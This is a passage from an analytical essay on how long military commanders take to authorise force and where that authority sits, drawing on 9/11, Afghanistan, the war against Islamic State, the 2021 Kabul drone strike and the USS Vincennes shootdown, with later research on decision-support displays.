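| Cheney's answer to the sector (10:31) | 16–21 minutes | Passing it on |
| The sector to the pilots over Washington | Never passed on | Making up one's mind about what the order meant |

The second row is hard to assign to a single source. Staff in Cleveland were waiting for someone with authority, while some of the people they were waiting for thought the Pentagon already knew. The steps also overlap, because the White House heard about the aircraft before the sector did. Cheney's deliberation took up almost none of the 59 minutes between the bomb threat at 9:32 and the chat message, so a more decisive leader could not have made the chain noticeably faster.

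### Why the sector held the order back

Arnold defended Marr at the hearing. The fighters over Washington had no particular aircraft to intercept, and under peacetime rules the sector trained to pass on permission to fire only once pilots needed it. General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded NORAD, said that he and his officers were as worried about making a mistake as about having to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. The US Navy had made such a mistake in 1988, when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

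Tim Roemer, one of the commissioners, objected that the later pilots hear about such an unusual order, the more likely they are to get it wrong. Eberhart replied that the risk falls if the order is first put into language that pilots understand. Both points have some force, and the sector could have addressed both by telling the pilots about the threat without passing on the permission to shoot, but it did not do that either. The lead pilot from Langley did not know that the danger came from airliners, and when he saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a Russian cruise missile launched from the sea.

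There had also been time to work out the rules. Miles Kara, who worked on the Commission's staff, later published recordings from the sector's operations floor. In Kara's *9-11: Rules of Engagement*, someone in the weapons section asks at 9:33, 58 minutes before the chat message, what they would do if they found the aircraft, and whether they would shoot it down with passengers on board. Jones describes the officer running the floor, Major Kevin Nasypany, asking his superiors much the same thing about a Delta airliner that the FAA wrongly suspected of being hijacked. He got no answer during the attacks. Settling the question during the search for aircraft would have taken no extra time, and the sector's officers might then have known what to do with Cheney's order.

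The recordings also show two officers at the sector giving different instructions. At about 10:52, one told pilots near Boston that permission to shoot remained with the sector. By about 11:06, according to Kara's earlier article on the same tapes, a colleague had briefed fighters from Syracuse on new guidance to protect major cities. They could engage an aircraft that ignored hand signals and attempts to divert it and kept approaching the city in a threatening way. This was pre-delegation with conditions the pilots could apply, but it reached them 35 minutes after the chat message and about an hour after the last hijacked aircraft had crashed.

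### The fighters from Andrews

A second route to the pilots bypassed NORAD. The 113th Wing of the District of Columbia Air National Guard flew F-16s from Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, but did not keep them on alert. Its commander, General David Wherley, heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters and contacted the agency. An agent with a telephone at each ear relayed instructions to him from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from the Vice President. Wherley's fighters were to defend the White House and "take out" anything in the air that threatened the Capitol.

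Wherley translated this as "weapons free", a military term that leaves the decision to shoot to the pilot, in this case the lead pilot of each flight. The first aircraft took off at 10:38 without that authority, but those that left from 10:42 onwards had it. This route took at least 27 minutes from Cheney's first authorisation, longer than the order took to reach the sector. It was more effective only because Wherley turned the instruction into an order his pilots recognised and gave it to them.

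Preparing the aircraft took much of the time. By Jones's account, the White House asked the squadron for a patrol about 20 minutes after the Pentagon was hit, roughly 40 minutes before the first take-off. The first fighter was unarmed. Witnesses disagreed about how the next pair was armed. Both had guns, but Eberhart recalled that they may have carried only training ammunition.

The shortcut also removed some checks. The lead pilot from Langley told Kara that he would have authenticated any order to shoot more than once, using codes to confirm that it was genuine. The Andrews pilots and staff whom Kara interviewed had no authentication tables. Bush, Cheney and NORAD did not know that the Andrews fighters were in the air. The Langley and Andrews fighters were now circling the same city under different commanders, and only the Andrews pilots were allowed to fire, using their own judgement.

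### Would a faster order have stopped United 93?

The Commission's staff estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and probably by 10:23. By that estimate, the order reached the sector 8 to 18 minutes too late. Even if Cheney's permission had been passed on instantly, the sector would have received it between 13 minutes before the aircraft arrived and 2 minutes after. It might still not have had time to find the aircraft on radar, direct the fighters to it and tell the pilots what they were looking for.

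Faster reporting would have gained much more. If Cleveland had telephoned the sector at 9:36, as it offered to, the sector would have had 37 to 47 minutes before United 93 would have reached Washington. The hijackers did not switch off the transponder, which identifies an aircraft on radar, until 9:41. The sector's staff never lost track of the Delta airliner, whose transponder stayed on, so they might well have found United 93 in those five minutes. Fighters were also available, because the sector had launched three from Langley after the FAA mistakenly reported that American 11 was still flying. They first flew the wrong way, out over the ocean, but reached Washington at about 10:00.

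Even with that much notice, a lack of authorisation might have prevented a shoot-down. Arnold testified that he would have used emergency powers to order the aircraft shot down, fully expecting the President to approve the order afterwards. But the Commission's staff thought it possible but unlikely that NORAD's commanders would have acted without Cheney's authorisation.

Eberhart went further and said that fighters could have shot down all four aircraft if the FAA had immediately passed on what it knew. For American 11 this looks optimistic. The FAA knew of that hijacking at about 8:25, and the Otis fighters took off 15 minutes after the sector heard of it. With the same preparation time, they would have left at 8:40 and had less than seven minutes to cover the 153 miles to New York. They would have had to fly at almost 1,400 miles (2,200 km) an hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept.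 11, Minute by Minute* (2004) gives their speed on the way to Manhattan as 575 miles an hour. To reach American 11 in time, they would have needed a much faster takeoff as well as an immediate warning.

### The aircraft that a quicker chain might have destroyed

At about 10:30 the shelter received a report of another hijacked aircraft, only five to ten miles away. The aircraft was actually a medical evacuation helicopter, but the people in the shelter believed they had a minute or two to act. They turned to Cheney, who again gave the order to engage, and a deputy national security adviser passed it to the Pentagon's conference call at 10:33.

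Cheney had now authorised an attack three times. The first two authorisations were for a hijacked airliner that had already crashed, and the third was for a helicopter on a medical flight.

Besides the helicopter, one of the sector's own Langley fighters might have been shot down. Shortly after 10:00 controllers noticed an unknown aircraft over the White House, and the sector began to intercept it. On Kara's recordings, a controller asks what the pilots should do besides intercept and is told that they have no clearance to shoot. By 10:13 the sector had realised that the unknown aircraft was the Langley fighter.

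A faster order would not necessarily have led a pilot to shoot down the helicopter or the other F-16. A pilot close enough to read a tail number would probably have recognised a helicopter, and certainly another F-16. The order to identify type and tail was therefore a useful safeguard, although officials in Washington thought they had given a much stronger order. But a pilot who believed the aircraft was a minute from the White House would have been under pressure to skip the identification.

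Better information would have helped with the false alarms too. At 10:08 the Command Center told FAA headquarters about black smoke at United 93's last reported position. If this report had reached the shelter, Cheney's aide might not have asked him to authorise an attack on the plane. But faster authorisation would have made it easier to shoot down any aircraft that people in the shelter believed was hijacked, even if they were wrong.

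### What changed afterwards

Belger testified that the FAA began changing its procedures the next morning. Its control centres got direct lines to NORAD, with instructions to call immediately. Controllers also had to report small deviations from course, lost radio contact and transponder faults, which they had previously handled themselves. A permanent conference call let several federal agencies hear about problems as they arose.

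By June 2004 NORAD was listening on the same network as the FAA and could see the pictures from almost 100 more radars. It could also send fighters towards a suspicious aircraft before anybody asked for them. When a commissioner asked whether the chain of command had become shorter, Eberhart said it had, but most of the reasons he gave were about getting information sooner.

NORAD's modelling suggested that, in a repeat of the first hijacking, commanders would have at least 17 minutes to decide, and fighters would be in position to fire for eight of those minutes. Eberhart wanted those eight minutes so that commanders could wait for a clearly hostile act, such as a dive towards a city. Until then, the hijacking might be an ordinary one, or the passengers might regain control of the aircraft.

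Belger was less confident about who would make the decision. A new agency, the Transportation Security Administration, had taken over some of the FAA's powers, and the military's role had grown. He urged the commissioners to have the agencies rehearse together, so that nobody would hesitate over who was in charge.

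## Afghanistan, 2001 and 2021: approving strikes on targets that move

On 7 October 2001, less than four weeks after the hijackings, the United States began bombing al-Qaeda and its hosts, the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan. Communications worked far better than they had on 11 September. Commanders in Saudi Arabia and Florida could watch the same live video from a drone over Kandahar, but they still lost targets, often because the officers who had aircraft ready lacked the authority to use them.

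### Two headquarters, eight time zones apart

General Tommy Franks ran the war from US Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. His air commander, Lieutenant General Charles Wald, worked in a new air operations centre at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, where officers assigned aircraft to targets and followed them on large screens. Benjamin Lambeth described the disputes between the two headquarters in *Air Power Against Terror* (2005), a study for RAND, an American research organisation. Central Command's air component commissioned the study, and Lambeth relied heavily on interviews with its commanders, so the study mostly presents the view from Saudi Arabia.

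The rules of engagement of 6 October required Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, to approve strikes on "sensitive" targets, including roads, power supplies and any Taliban leader whose death might have political consequences. This had proved unworkable by the end of the second day, and Franks received authority over most of these targets. In November he passed that authority to his operations director, who also worked in Tampa. The air commander in Saudi Arabia never received it. If a strike carried any risk to civilians, his staff had to seek approval from Florida or Washington, and often had to wake someone to do so.

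The British government could also refuse targets for American bombers flying from Diego Garcia, its island territory in the Indian Ocean. Officials in London eventually tired of phone calls at four in the morning and gave their senior officer in Tampa more authority.

Lambeth traces the approval procedure to habit. For ten years Central Command had policed a no-fly zone over southern Iraq, where it typically ordered about one retaliatory strike a week and the operations centre asked permission for almost everything. Central Command kept this system in Afghanistan, where, according to the Pentagon, 90 per cent of the targets moved or appeared without notice.

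Getting approval also took work inside the operations centre. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005) describes a team of five who handled urgent targets. They often collected signatures by walking from desk to desk, although the military lawyer sat in another part of the building and the specialists who calculated precise coordinates worked elsewhere. But the slowest step was usually getting permission from Tampa, which sometimes took hours.

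After about ten days of bombing, Central Command introduced engagement zones, areas where aircraft could attack targets not in the day's plan. According to the RAND study, crews still needed Central Command's approval before attacking anything that moved there. Kometer says that strikes inside a zone could go ahead without it. They could both be right if Central Command approved targets before a zone was opened, as it did in one case. When sensors found two armoured vehicles and a rocket launcher north-east of Kandahar, the operations centre sent the targets to Central Command in Tampa for approval, and staff asked the CIA and the special forces whether they had anybody nearby. After these checks, the centre opened a zone one mile across for a few hours and sent in fighters. A participant told Lambeth that this process caused delays but kept American aircraft from hitting their own side.

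### Nineteen minutes and three days

Some strikes went quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) describes one against Taliban troops and tanks that had gathered on a ridge. A forward air controller, who directs aircraft from the ground, measured their position with a laser and sent the coordinates to the operations centre. The centre passed them to a B-52 overhead, which bombed the ridge 19 minutes after the process began. The controller was close enough to be sure of the target and had pre-delegated authority to call for strikes on tanks in that area, which removed the wait for approval.

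Checking another target took three days. General Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Afghan ally of the Americans, learned that a Taliban commander was using his old house near Mazar-i-Sharif as a headquarters. A drone found the house, and an aircraft could have destroyed it within minutes. But Central Command's intelligence director wanted a second source and sent photographs to Afghanistan for Dostum to confirm. By the time the photographs reached him, the Taliban had moved out. The RAND study calls the delay excessive, but adds that Dostum had several times tried to get American aircraft to bomb his rivals. The staff therefore had good reason to check, but sending photographs to Afghanistan was a very slow way to do it.

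In a third case, Franks promptly approved an attack on a convoy of an estimated 1,500 fighters near Mazar-i-Sharif, on condition that it contained only enemy soldiers. A closer look showed about 500 people, who dispersed before anyone could identify them. Delegating more authority would not have helped unless a lower-ranking officer had been willing to attack without knowing who the people were.

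Strikes could also fail for lack of a trained observer. Two special forces teams landed on 19 October. One had an air controller with equipment for fixing coordinates, and that team succeeded at once. The other could only describe where the enemy was in relation to itself. According to Kometer, the operations centre worked out a position and had a B-52 drop cluster bombs to test it. The team reported that the bombs had landed a mile east of the target. The centre moved the next drop more than a mile to the west, but the team reported that it had landed two miles east. It took over a week to get the second team the people and equipment it needed.

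### The convoy at Kandahar

The most disputed of the lost targets was a convoy that may have carried Mullah Mohammed Omar, the Taliban's leader. An armed CIA drone found it near Kandahar on the first night of the war, according to Lambeth, or the second, according to Kometer.

In Lambeth's version, the operations centre asked to attack immediately. Franks was inclined to agree, but his legal adviser warned that the convoy might be a trick to make the Americans kill civilians. The adviser also hesitated because Omar might count as a foreign leader, whom the government could not lawfully assassinate, and because the legal staff had not yet reviewed the drone's missile. Franks's headquarters called the Pentagon. Rumsfeld approved at once, but by then the man they took for Omar had gone, and the drone fired at the people who remained.

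Franks tells it differently in his memoirs, which Kometer summarises. He says he asked the operations centre to set up a zone so that aircraft could bomb the convoy in open country, but the centre was too slow. He then had the drone fire at a vehicle in the city. The survivors drove to another building, and he called Rumsfeld only then, because bombing the building might kill civilians. He insists his lawyer agreed to every target.

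Brigadier General David Deptula, who directed the operations centre, remembers having F-18 fighters 20 miles away. He was on the phone with a contact in Tampa, and Wald was trying to reach Franks for permission, when a vehicle on the screen blew up without warning.

Each of these men had a decision to defend, and their accounts contradict one another. But they agree that people in different places were watching the same pictures without knowing what the others intended. Kometer concludes that none of them understood the whole situation. The operations centre directly controlled the fighters, but the authority to use them lay with Franks's headquarters.

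The legal questions did not depend on where the convoy was going, and Lambeth reasonably asks why nobody had settled them in the three weeks of preparation before the bombing. The officers in Rome, New York, had likewise left open the question of shooting down an airliner until the order came.

According to one report, the operations centre had senior Taliban or al-Qaeda figures in view as many as ten times in the first six weeks but never got clearance to strike in time. This number is hard to assess because a strike that does not happen leaves no site to inspect, so a mistaken identification can be counted permanently as a lost opportunity.

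### Did better communications shorten the chain?

According to the RAND study, the time needed to get data from a sensor to an aircraft fell from hours or even days to less than ten minutes in many cases. But approval took longer than before, which often cancelled the gain.

Lambeth thinks the new links also moved decisions up the chain of command, and that senior people often intervened simply because they could. During Operation Anaconda, a ground battle in March 2002, Major General Franklin Hagenbeck commanded from Bagram in Afghanistan while staffs in the Persian Gulf, Tampa and the Pentagon watched the same drone video. They kept calling his headquarters with questions and suggestions. The calls became less frequent after his staff began posting detailed reports several times a day. Drone video was also a poor basis for supervision because it showed a tiny part of the battlefield and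 drew attention away from the rest.

Kometer puts more weight on politics. He compared four American air wars and found that the more detailed the restrictions governments imposed, the more closely theatre commanders held on to decisions about targets. The 1999 Kosovo war supports his finding. At first, experienced pilots could approve targets themselves. On 14 April one of them mistakenly directed an attack on a column of civilian vehicles. Commanders tightened the rules, and pilots became so cautious that they asked the operations centre about most targets. Officers there often had to decide from a description relayed by radio, so they knew less than the pilot who was asking. In the last two weeks of the war, Serbian troops came into the open to fight, and commanders let the pilots approve targets again within a set area.

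Authority to approve strikes moved up and then down in less than three months, though the equipment stayed much the same. It moved down again before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Franks delegated approval of strikes on many urgent targets to his air commander. Live video and satellite links let a general in Florida approve a single strike in Afghanistan, and fear of the consequences of a mistake gave him a reason to do so. Better communications alone are therefore unlikely to shorten a chain of command while that fear remains.

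### The case for approval in Florida

Doctrine favours placing authority where the best information is. In 2001 the information was spread across several places. The operations centre knew more about aircraft and weapons, but headquarters in Tampa often had a fuller picture of the enemy because intelligence agencies refused to let some of their material leave the United States. Tampa also knew more about secret CIA and special forces operations. Many key people in the operations centre did not know that the two teams had landed on 19 October, so an officer there who approved a strike alone could have unknowingly killed Americans.

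The strikes also carried political risk. Pakistan might have stopped letting American aircraft cross its airspace if many civilians had died, and President George W. Bush wanted to avoid any impression of a war against Islam. Despite his criticism, Lambeth considers the strict rules entirely justified, but he argues that the air commander should have been the one to apply them.

Smith writes in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* that, early in the campaign, compressed timelines contributed to higher civilian casualties than expected. Smith wants staffs to have fast, repeatable ways to estimate civilian harm, choose weapons and calculate coordinates, so that they can still do this work properly when a target is about to move.

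But central control did not reliably prevent mistakes. On 16 October a Navy fighter bombed a warehouse in Kabul that the Red Cross was using. Ten days later American aircraft bombed the same complex because Central Command, which insisted on checking everybody else's targets, had not taken it off its own target list.

The method of estimating civilian harm was crude. Staff drew a circle around the target for each type of bomb and checked what lay inside it. This did not account for the thick walls around most Afghan compounds. Photographs taken after strikes repeatedly showed that these walls had stopped the fragments. As a result, some strikes were refused to protect people who were not in danger.

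### Delegation in the war against Islamic State

In August 2014, the United States began bombing Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, and many of the same problems returned. War on the Rocks reports that the group moved oil trucks, cash, weapons and fighters before American forces could get planned strikes approved.

This time commanders gradually passed authority down, according to Lambeth's *Gradualism to a Fault* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). For the first year, a four-star general at Central Command had to approve any strike that might cause significant civilian casualties. From September 2015 the task force commander in the region could approve these strikes, and he passed that authority to the one-star generals who oversaw two "strike cells", the offices in Baghdad and Erbil that ran the attacks. About a year later, colonels in those cells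 received it as well. Lambeth says there were finally enough approvers to cover day and night. This is like adding officers to serve the same queue, so nobody has to review each request faster.

The number of civilians at risk still determined who approved a strike, according to Colonel Steve Warren, a spokesman quoted in Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). The strikes most dangerous to civilians might still go to Central Command. This arrangement takes more time over decisions where a mistake would be worst, but it relies on the first estimate of how many civilians are at risk. If the staff believe a building is empty, the request goes to a junior officer, even if many people are inside.

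A December 2016 directive went further and let some coalition troops near Mosul call for strikes without going through a strike cell. Another spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, said in Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) that this made support more responsive and kept it very precise. Iraqi forces advanced faster afterwards, though many other things affect the speed of an advance.

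Bomb totals do not settle the matter either. Coalition aircraft dropped 3,227 bombs in November 2015, two months after the first delegation, compared with fewer than 200 a month at the start of the war. But by then Washington had also allowed new kinds of target. The monthly total was still only slightly above 3,000 in mid-2016, before the colonels received their authority. Lambeth believes that the restrictive first year and the poor planning behind it prolonged the war by two years or more. Yet faster approval would not have restored the air staffs' skill in choosing important fixed targets, which he reports they had largely lost, or shortened the time Iraqi troops needed to recover from their defeats of 2014.

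On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers, and more than 100 civilians died. American investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there, and that neither the Americans nor the Iraqis had known that families were sheltering inside. The Cipher Brief notes that, until the rules changed three months before the bombing, certain strikes had needed the approval of the task force commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend. It cites the argument in a Defense Department manual that senior commanders understand the wider situation better and have more resources for extra precautions.

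It is unclear whether Townsend would have stopped this strike. He could not have weighed the lives of people he did not know were there. He might have waited for a drone to watch the building, but the snipers were still firing on Iraqi soldiers. The case shows what delegation can put at risk, but not that delegation caused the deaths.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In August 2021 American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport as the Taliban returned to power. On 26 August a suicide bomber from Islamic State's Afghan branch killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans there. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla.

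Three days later, drone crews followed a white Corolla around the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts watched men load containers into the car and thought the containers held explosives, but they almost certainly held water. When Ahmadi reached his home, a drone fired a missile at the car, killing him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

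General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command, admitted the mistake on 17 September and attributed it to extreme time pressure. He said his forces had expected an imminent attack and had no time to learn the normal routine of the people they were watching, which they would have done before a planned strike. They did have eight hours, though, and many of the approvals that officers had complained about in 2001 took less time than that. Eight hours was long enough to gather many observations, but the analysts interpreted them all the same way.

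Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings in November. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, the airport bomber was thought to have carried explosives in a computer bag, so a computer bag that changed hands during Ahmadi's day looked suspicious. People in the strike cell and those supporting them from elsewhere also failed to share everything they knew. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily have missed this at the time.

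If approval had come too late that afternoon, Ahmadi would probably have driven away, and officers might have remembered him as a terrorist who escaped. This is a reason to be cautious about the reports that slow approvals let senior Taliban and al-Qaeda figures escape in 2001.

Said recommended better sharing of information during a strike, a review of the checks for civilians, and procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as assigning someone in the strike cell to question the prevailing view. That person could have asked, while the crews were still following the car, what else the containers might hold. This would not have added another level of approval at the end, and Said did not propose sending strike decisions to a higher headquarters.

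## USS Vincennes, 1988: judgement under a few minutes of pressure

On 3 July 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had less than four minutes to work out what was approaching his ship in the Persian Gulf, compared with the eight hours available to the analysts who followed the white Corolla through Kabul. His crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, and he fired two missiles at it. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing on its regular route from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died.

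The crew asked one superior for permission to fire on the aircraft and had an answer within about a minute, so waiting for approval added little to the pressure. The ship's computers recorded radar measurements and many of the operators' button presses, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the data with what people said they had seen. Their findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The recordings are stronger evidence than the conclusions about blame, because American officers were judging other American officers.

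### A gun battle and a take-off

American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, after the ship's captain decided the aircraft was no threat. The US military then revised its rules of engagement to make clear captains need not wait for an opponent to shoot first. On 18 April 1988 Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships in the Gulf. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

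At about 06:15 GMT on 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and Rogers took the ship towards them at high speed. At 06:39 the ship asked for permission to fire on the boats. Its superiors first made it confirm that the boats were not leaving, then gave permission at 06:41. The ship opened fire at 06:43 and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

Flight 655 took off four minutes later, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Standing instructions told American crews to label any aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. The Vincennes began broadcasting warnings at 06:49 and got no reply. The pilot was busy with the climb and two control centres, and was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. The warnings also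 did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

The table sets the ship's recorded data beside what its crew reported and did. A nautical mile is 1.85 km.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | Reported a possible F-14 |
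| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; headquarters agreed but told them to warn it first |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Still reported the height correctly |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Reported that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 11 | Climbing | Rogers turned the firing key |
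| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The officers who reviewed the case estimated the time available at between less than a minute and seven minutes, because they measured from different events. About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. Once the crew started reporting a descent, only 20 to 30 seconds remained.

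Rogers had reasons not to wait much longer. Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and his ship's defences were less effective against targets closer than 10. At 380 knots, the aircraft covered a nautical mile every nine or ten seconds.

### How a climbing airliner became a descending fighter

The crew's first error was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14. Its transponder was answering radio queries with the code 6760, in a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. At about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a different code, in a military mode, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment queried aircraft at a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved. He had left it on the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty's team thought that a military aircraft on the ground there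 could have answered, since the weather carried radio signals unusually far. The crew never saw the code again during the approach, but another operator had already put the label "F-14" on the large display.

In the last half-minute, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports over an internal voice circuit, began saying wrongly that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this in every gap in the conversation because he feared the gun battle was making the officers forget about the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

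Rogers relied on an experienced air-defence officer who sat beside him. The officer could have read the aircraft's height from his own console, but he passed the reports on without checking them. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. He was the officer best placed to catch the error, but reporting to headquarters by radio took up some of his attention. Headquarters gave its approval quickly, but it had no usable live data link and could not check his account.

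The reason the coordinator reported a descent remains uncertain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty's team also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out only the aircraft's decreasing distance from the ship, which listeners mistook for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen.

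The crew may also have mixed up track numbers. The ship had first given the airliner the number 4474 and then changed it to 4131. The old number later appeared on a friendly aircraft about 110 nautical miles away, and one operator called up that number for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 to 450 knots that some of the crew later remembered for the airliner. The investigators ruled out a fault that gave two aircraft the same number, but someone could still have used the old one.

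The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several crew members recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet, and one of them, the air controllers' supervisor, recalled that it was then six nautical miles away. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, while it was falling into the sea. The first public statements repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at first that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts his account with the Department's report, which found that the aircraft was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly.

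The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. He still considered the decision prudent, given what the crew had told Rogers, and found no negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the officer faulted for passing on unverified information as Lieutenant Commander Lustig. The U.S. Department of Defense withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

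On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, two of the crew concluded that the aircraft was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims. They said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain noted a height of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. The data could therefore be read correctly in the time available, at least by people under less pressure. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

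### What too little time does to judgement

Working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, overloads quickly in a ship's operations room. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) estimates that an officer would ideally use about twelve kinds of information to judge one aircraft. Several aircraft may need attention at once, and the values keep changing. In the same researchers' simulator tests, experienced officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. This is good evidence that the error on the Vincennes was an ordinary one, though it does not establish that the coordinator made it because of overloaded working memory.

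Attention also narrows under pressure, so that one task crowds out the others. Rogers kept his display on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. At 06:50 a round jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the operations room. The same fixation on single tasks appeared in the simulator tests, so it can occur without a real battle.

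People's expectations affect what they notice and how much weight they give it. During the approach, one officer on the Vincennes stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and the crew went on treating it as an F-14. In the simulator, some teams also kept their first assessment of an aircraft throughout the exercise, whatever they learned later. The analysts in Kabul made a similar error with far more time, so extra time helps only if somebody uses it to test the first assessment.

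Psychologists also describe a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because every further check takes time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each report takes ten seconds to obtain and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The majority of three reports is then wrong about 10 per cent of the time, but the two extra reports take 20 seconds, in which the airliner covered about two nautical miles.

The gain in accuracy from waiting for more reports depends on the reports being independent. At least four people on the Vincennes believed the aircraft was descending, but they may have got the idea from one another. Rogers waited, letting the aircraft come from 20 nautical miles to about 11, and the reports he received became less accurate during that time.

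Haste can also cause delay. As the ship prepared to fire, the system prompted the inexperienced officer coordinating the ship's air defence to select a weapon, but he pressed "engage" four times instead. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

### Recognising a familiar pattern

Nobody on the Vincennes could have done a formal analysis in four minutes, because it requires listing every option, scoring each on several criteria, weighting the scores and picking the highest total. Hutchins and colleagues contrast this method with recognition-primed decision-making, the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced people decide under time pressure. Klein proposed that they rarely compare options. Instead, they recognise a situation as a kind they have met before, which brings a usual response to mind. They then check whether that response will work and,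 if it seems to, carry it out.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports an earlier analysis of how officers who run air defence on ships make decisions. When they assessed a situation, 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to something they had seen before, and another 12 per cent involved building a new explanation. When they chose what to do, they recognised a suitable standard tactic in 94 per cent of cases. These figures do not measure how often the officers were right.

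Recognition works badly when different situations look alike. An aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas during a gun battle and ignored warnings matched what had happened on 18 April. In the crew's experience, airliners flew higher and kept to the centre line of the corridor. Flight 655 was low because it had just taken off, and it was a little over three nautical miles from the centre line of a corridor 20 nautical miles wide. Hutchins and colleagues' rule of thumb is that aircraft above 20,000 feet are rarely threats, those below 10,000 feet are more suspicious, and those in between are hard to judge. The airliner entered that middle band about two minutes before the missile hit.

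### Better displays and team training

The attacks on the Stark and Flight 655 led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers wanted displays that suited the way officers already think, and they deliberately left the decision with people. Crowe had suggested in 1988 that the main display should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The researchers designed a small arrow for this, along with a graph of each aircraft's past height and distance, a timeline of the actions the ship should take, and a list of evidence for and against the current assessment. The list also included the assumptions behind that assessment, such as that an aircraft was carrying a weapon.

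Morrison and colleagues tested an early version in a simulator with eight expert teams. They focused on each team's captain and tactical action officer, who helps run the battle. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft arriving in a short time. Each team played two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added, and the researchers varied the order.

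| Measure | Effect of adding the new display |
|---|---|
| Identifying the most important contacts | Significantly better early and midway; no difference late |
| Defending in time against imminent threats | Significantly better |
| Warning aircraft or aiming fire-control radar at them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk about the most important contacts | No significant difference |

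The officers were looking at the new display in 66 per cent of the moments that observers sampled, and rated its usefulness at almost 6 out of 7. The early gain is valuable because a team that spots the important aircraft sooner has more choices left. But the experiment was small, and the display's designers also tested it. The officers' actions improved most clearly in defending against real threats. The evidence that the display helped them avoid attacking neutral aircraft, the error made on the Vincennes, came from their own opinions.

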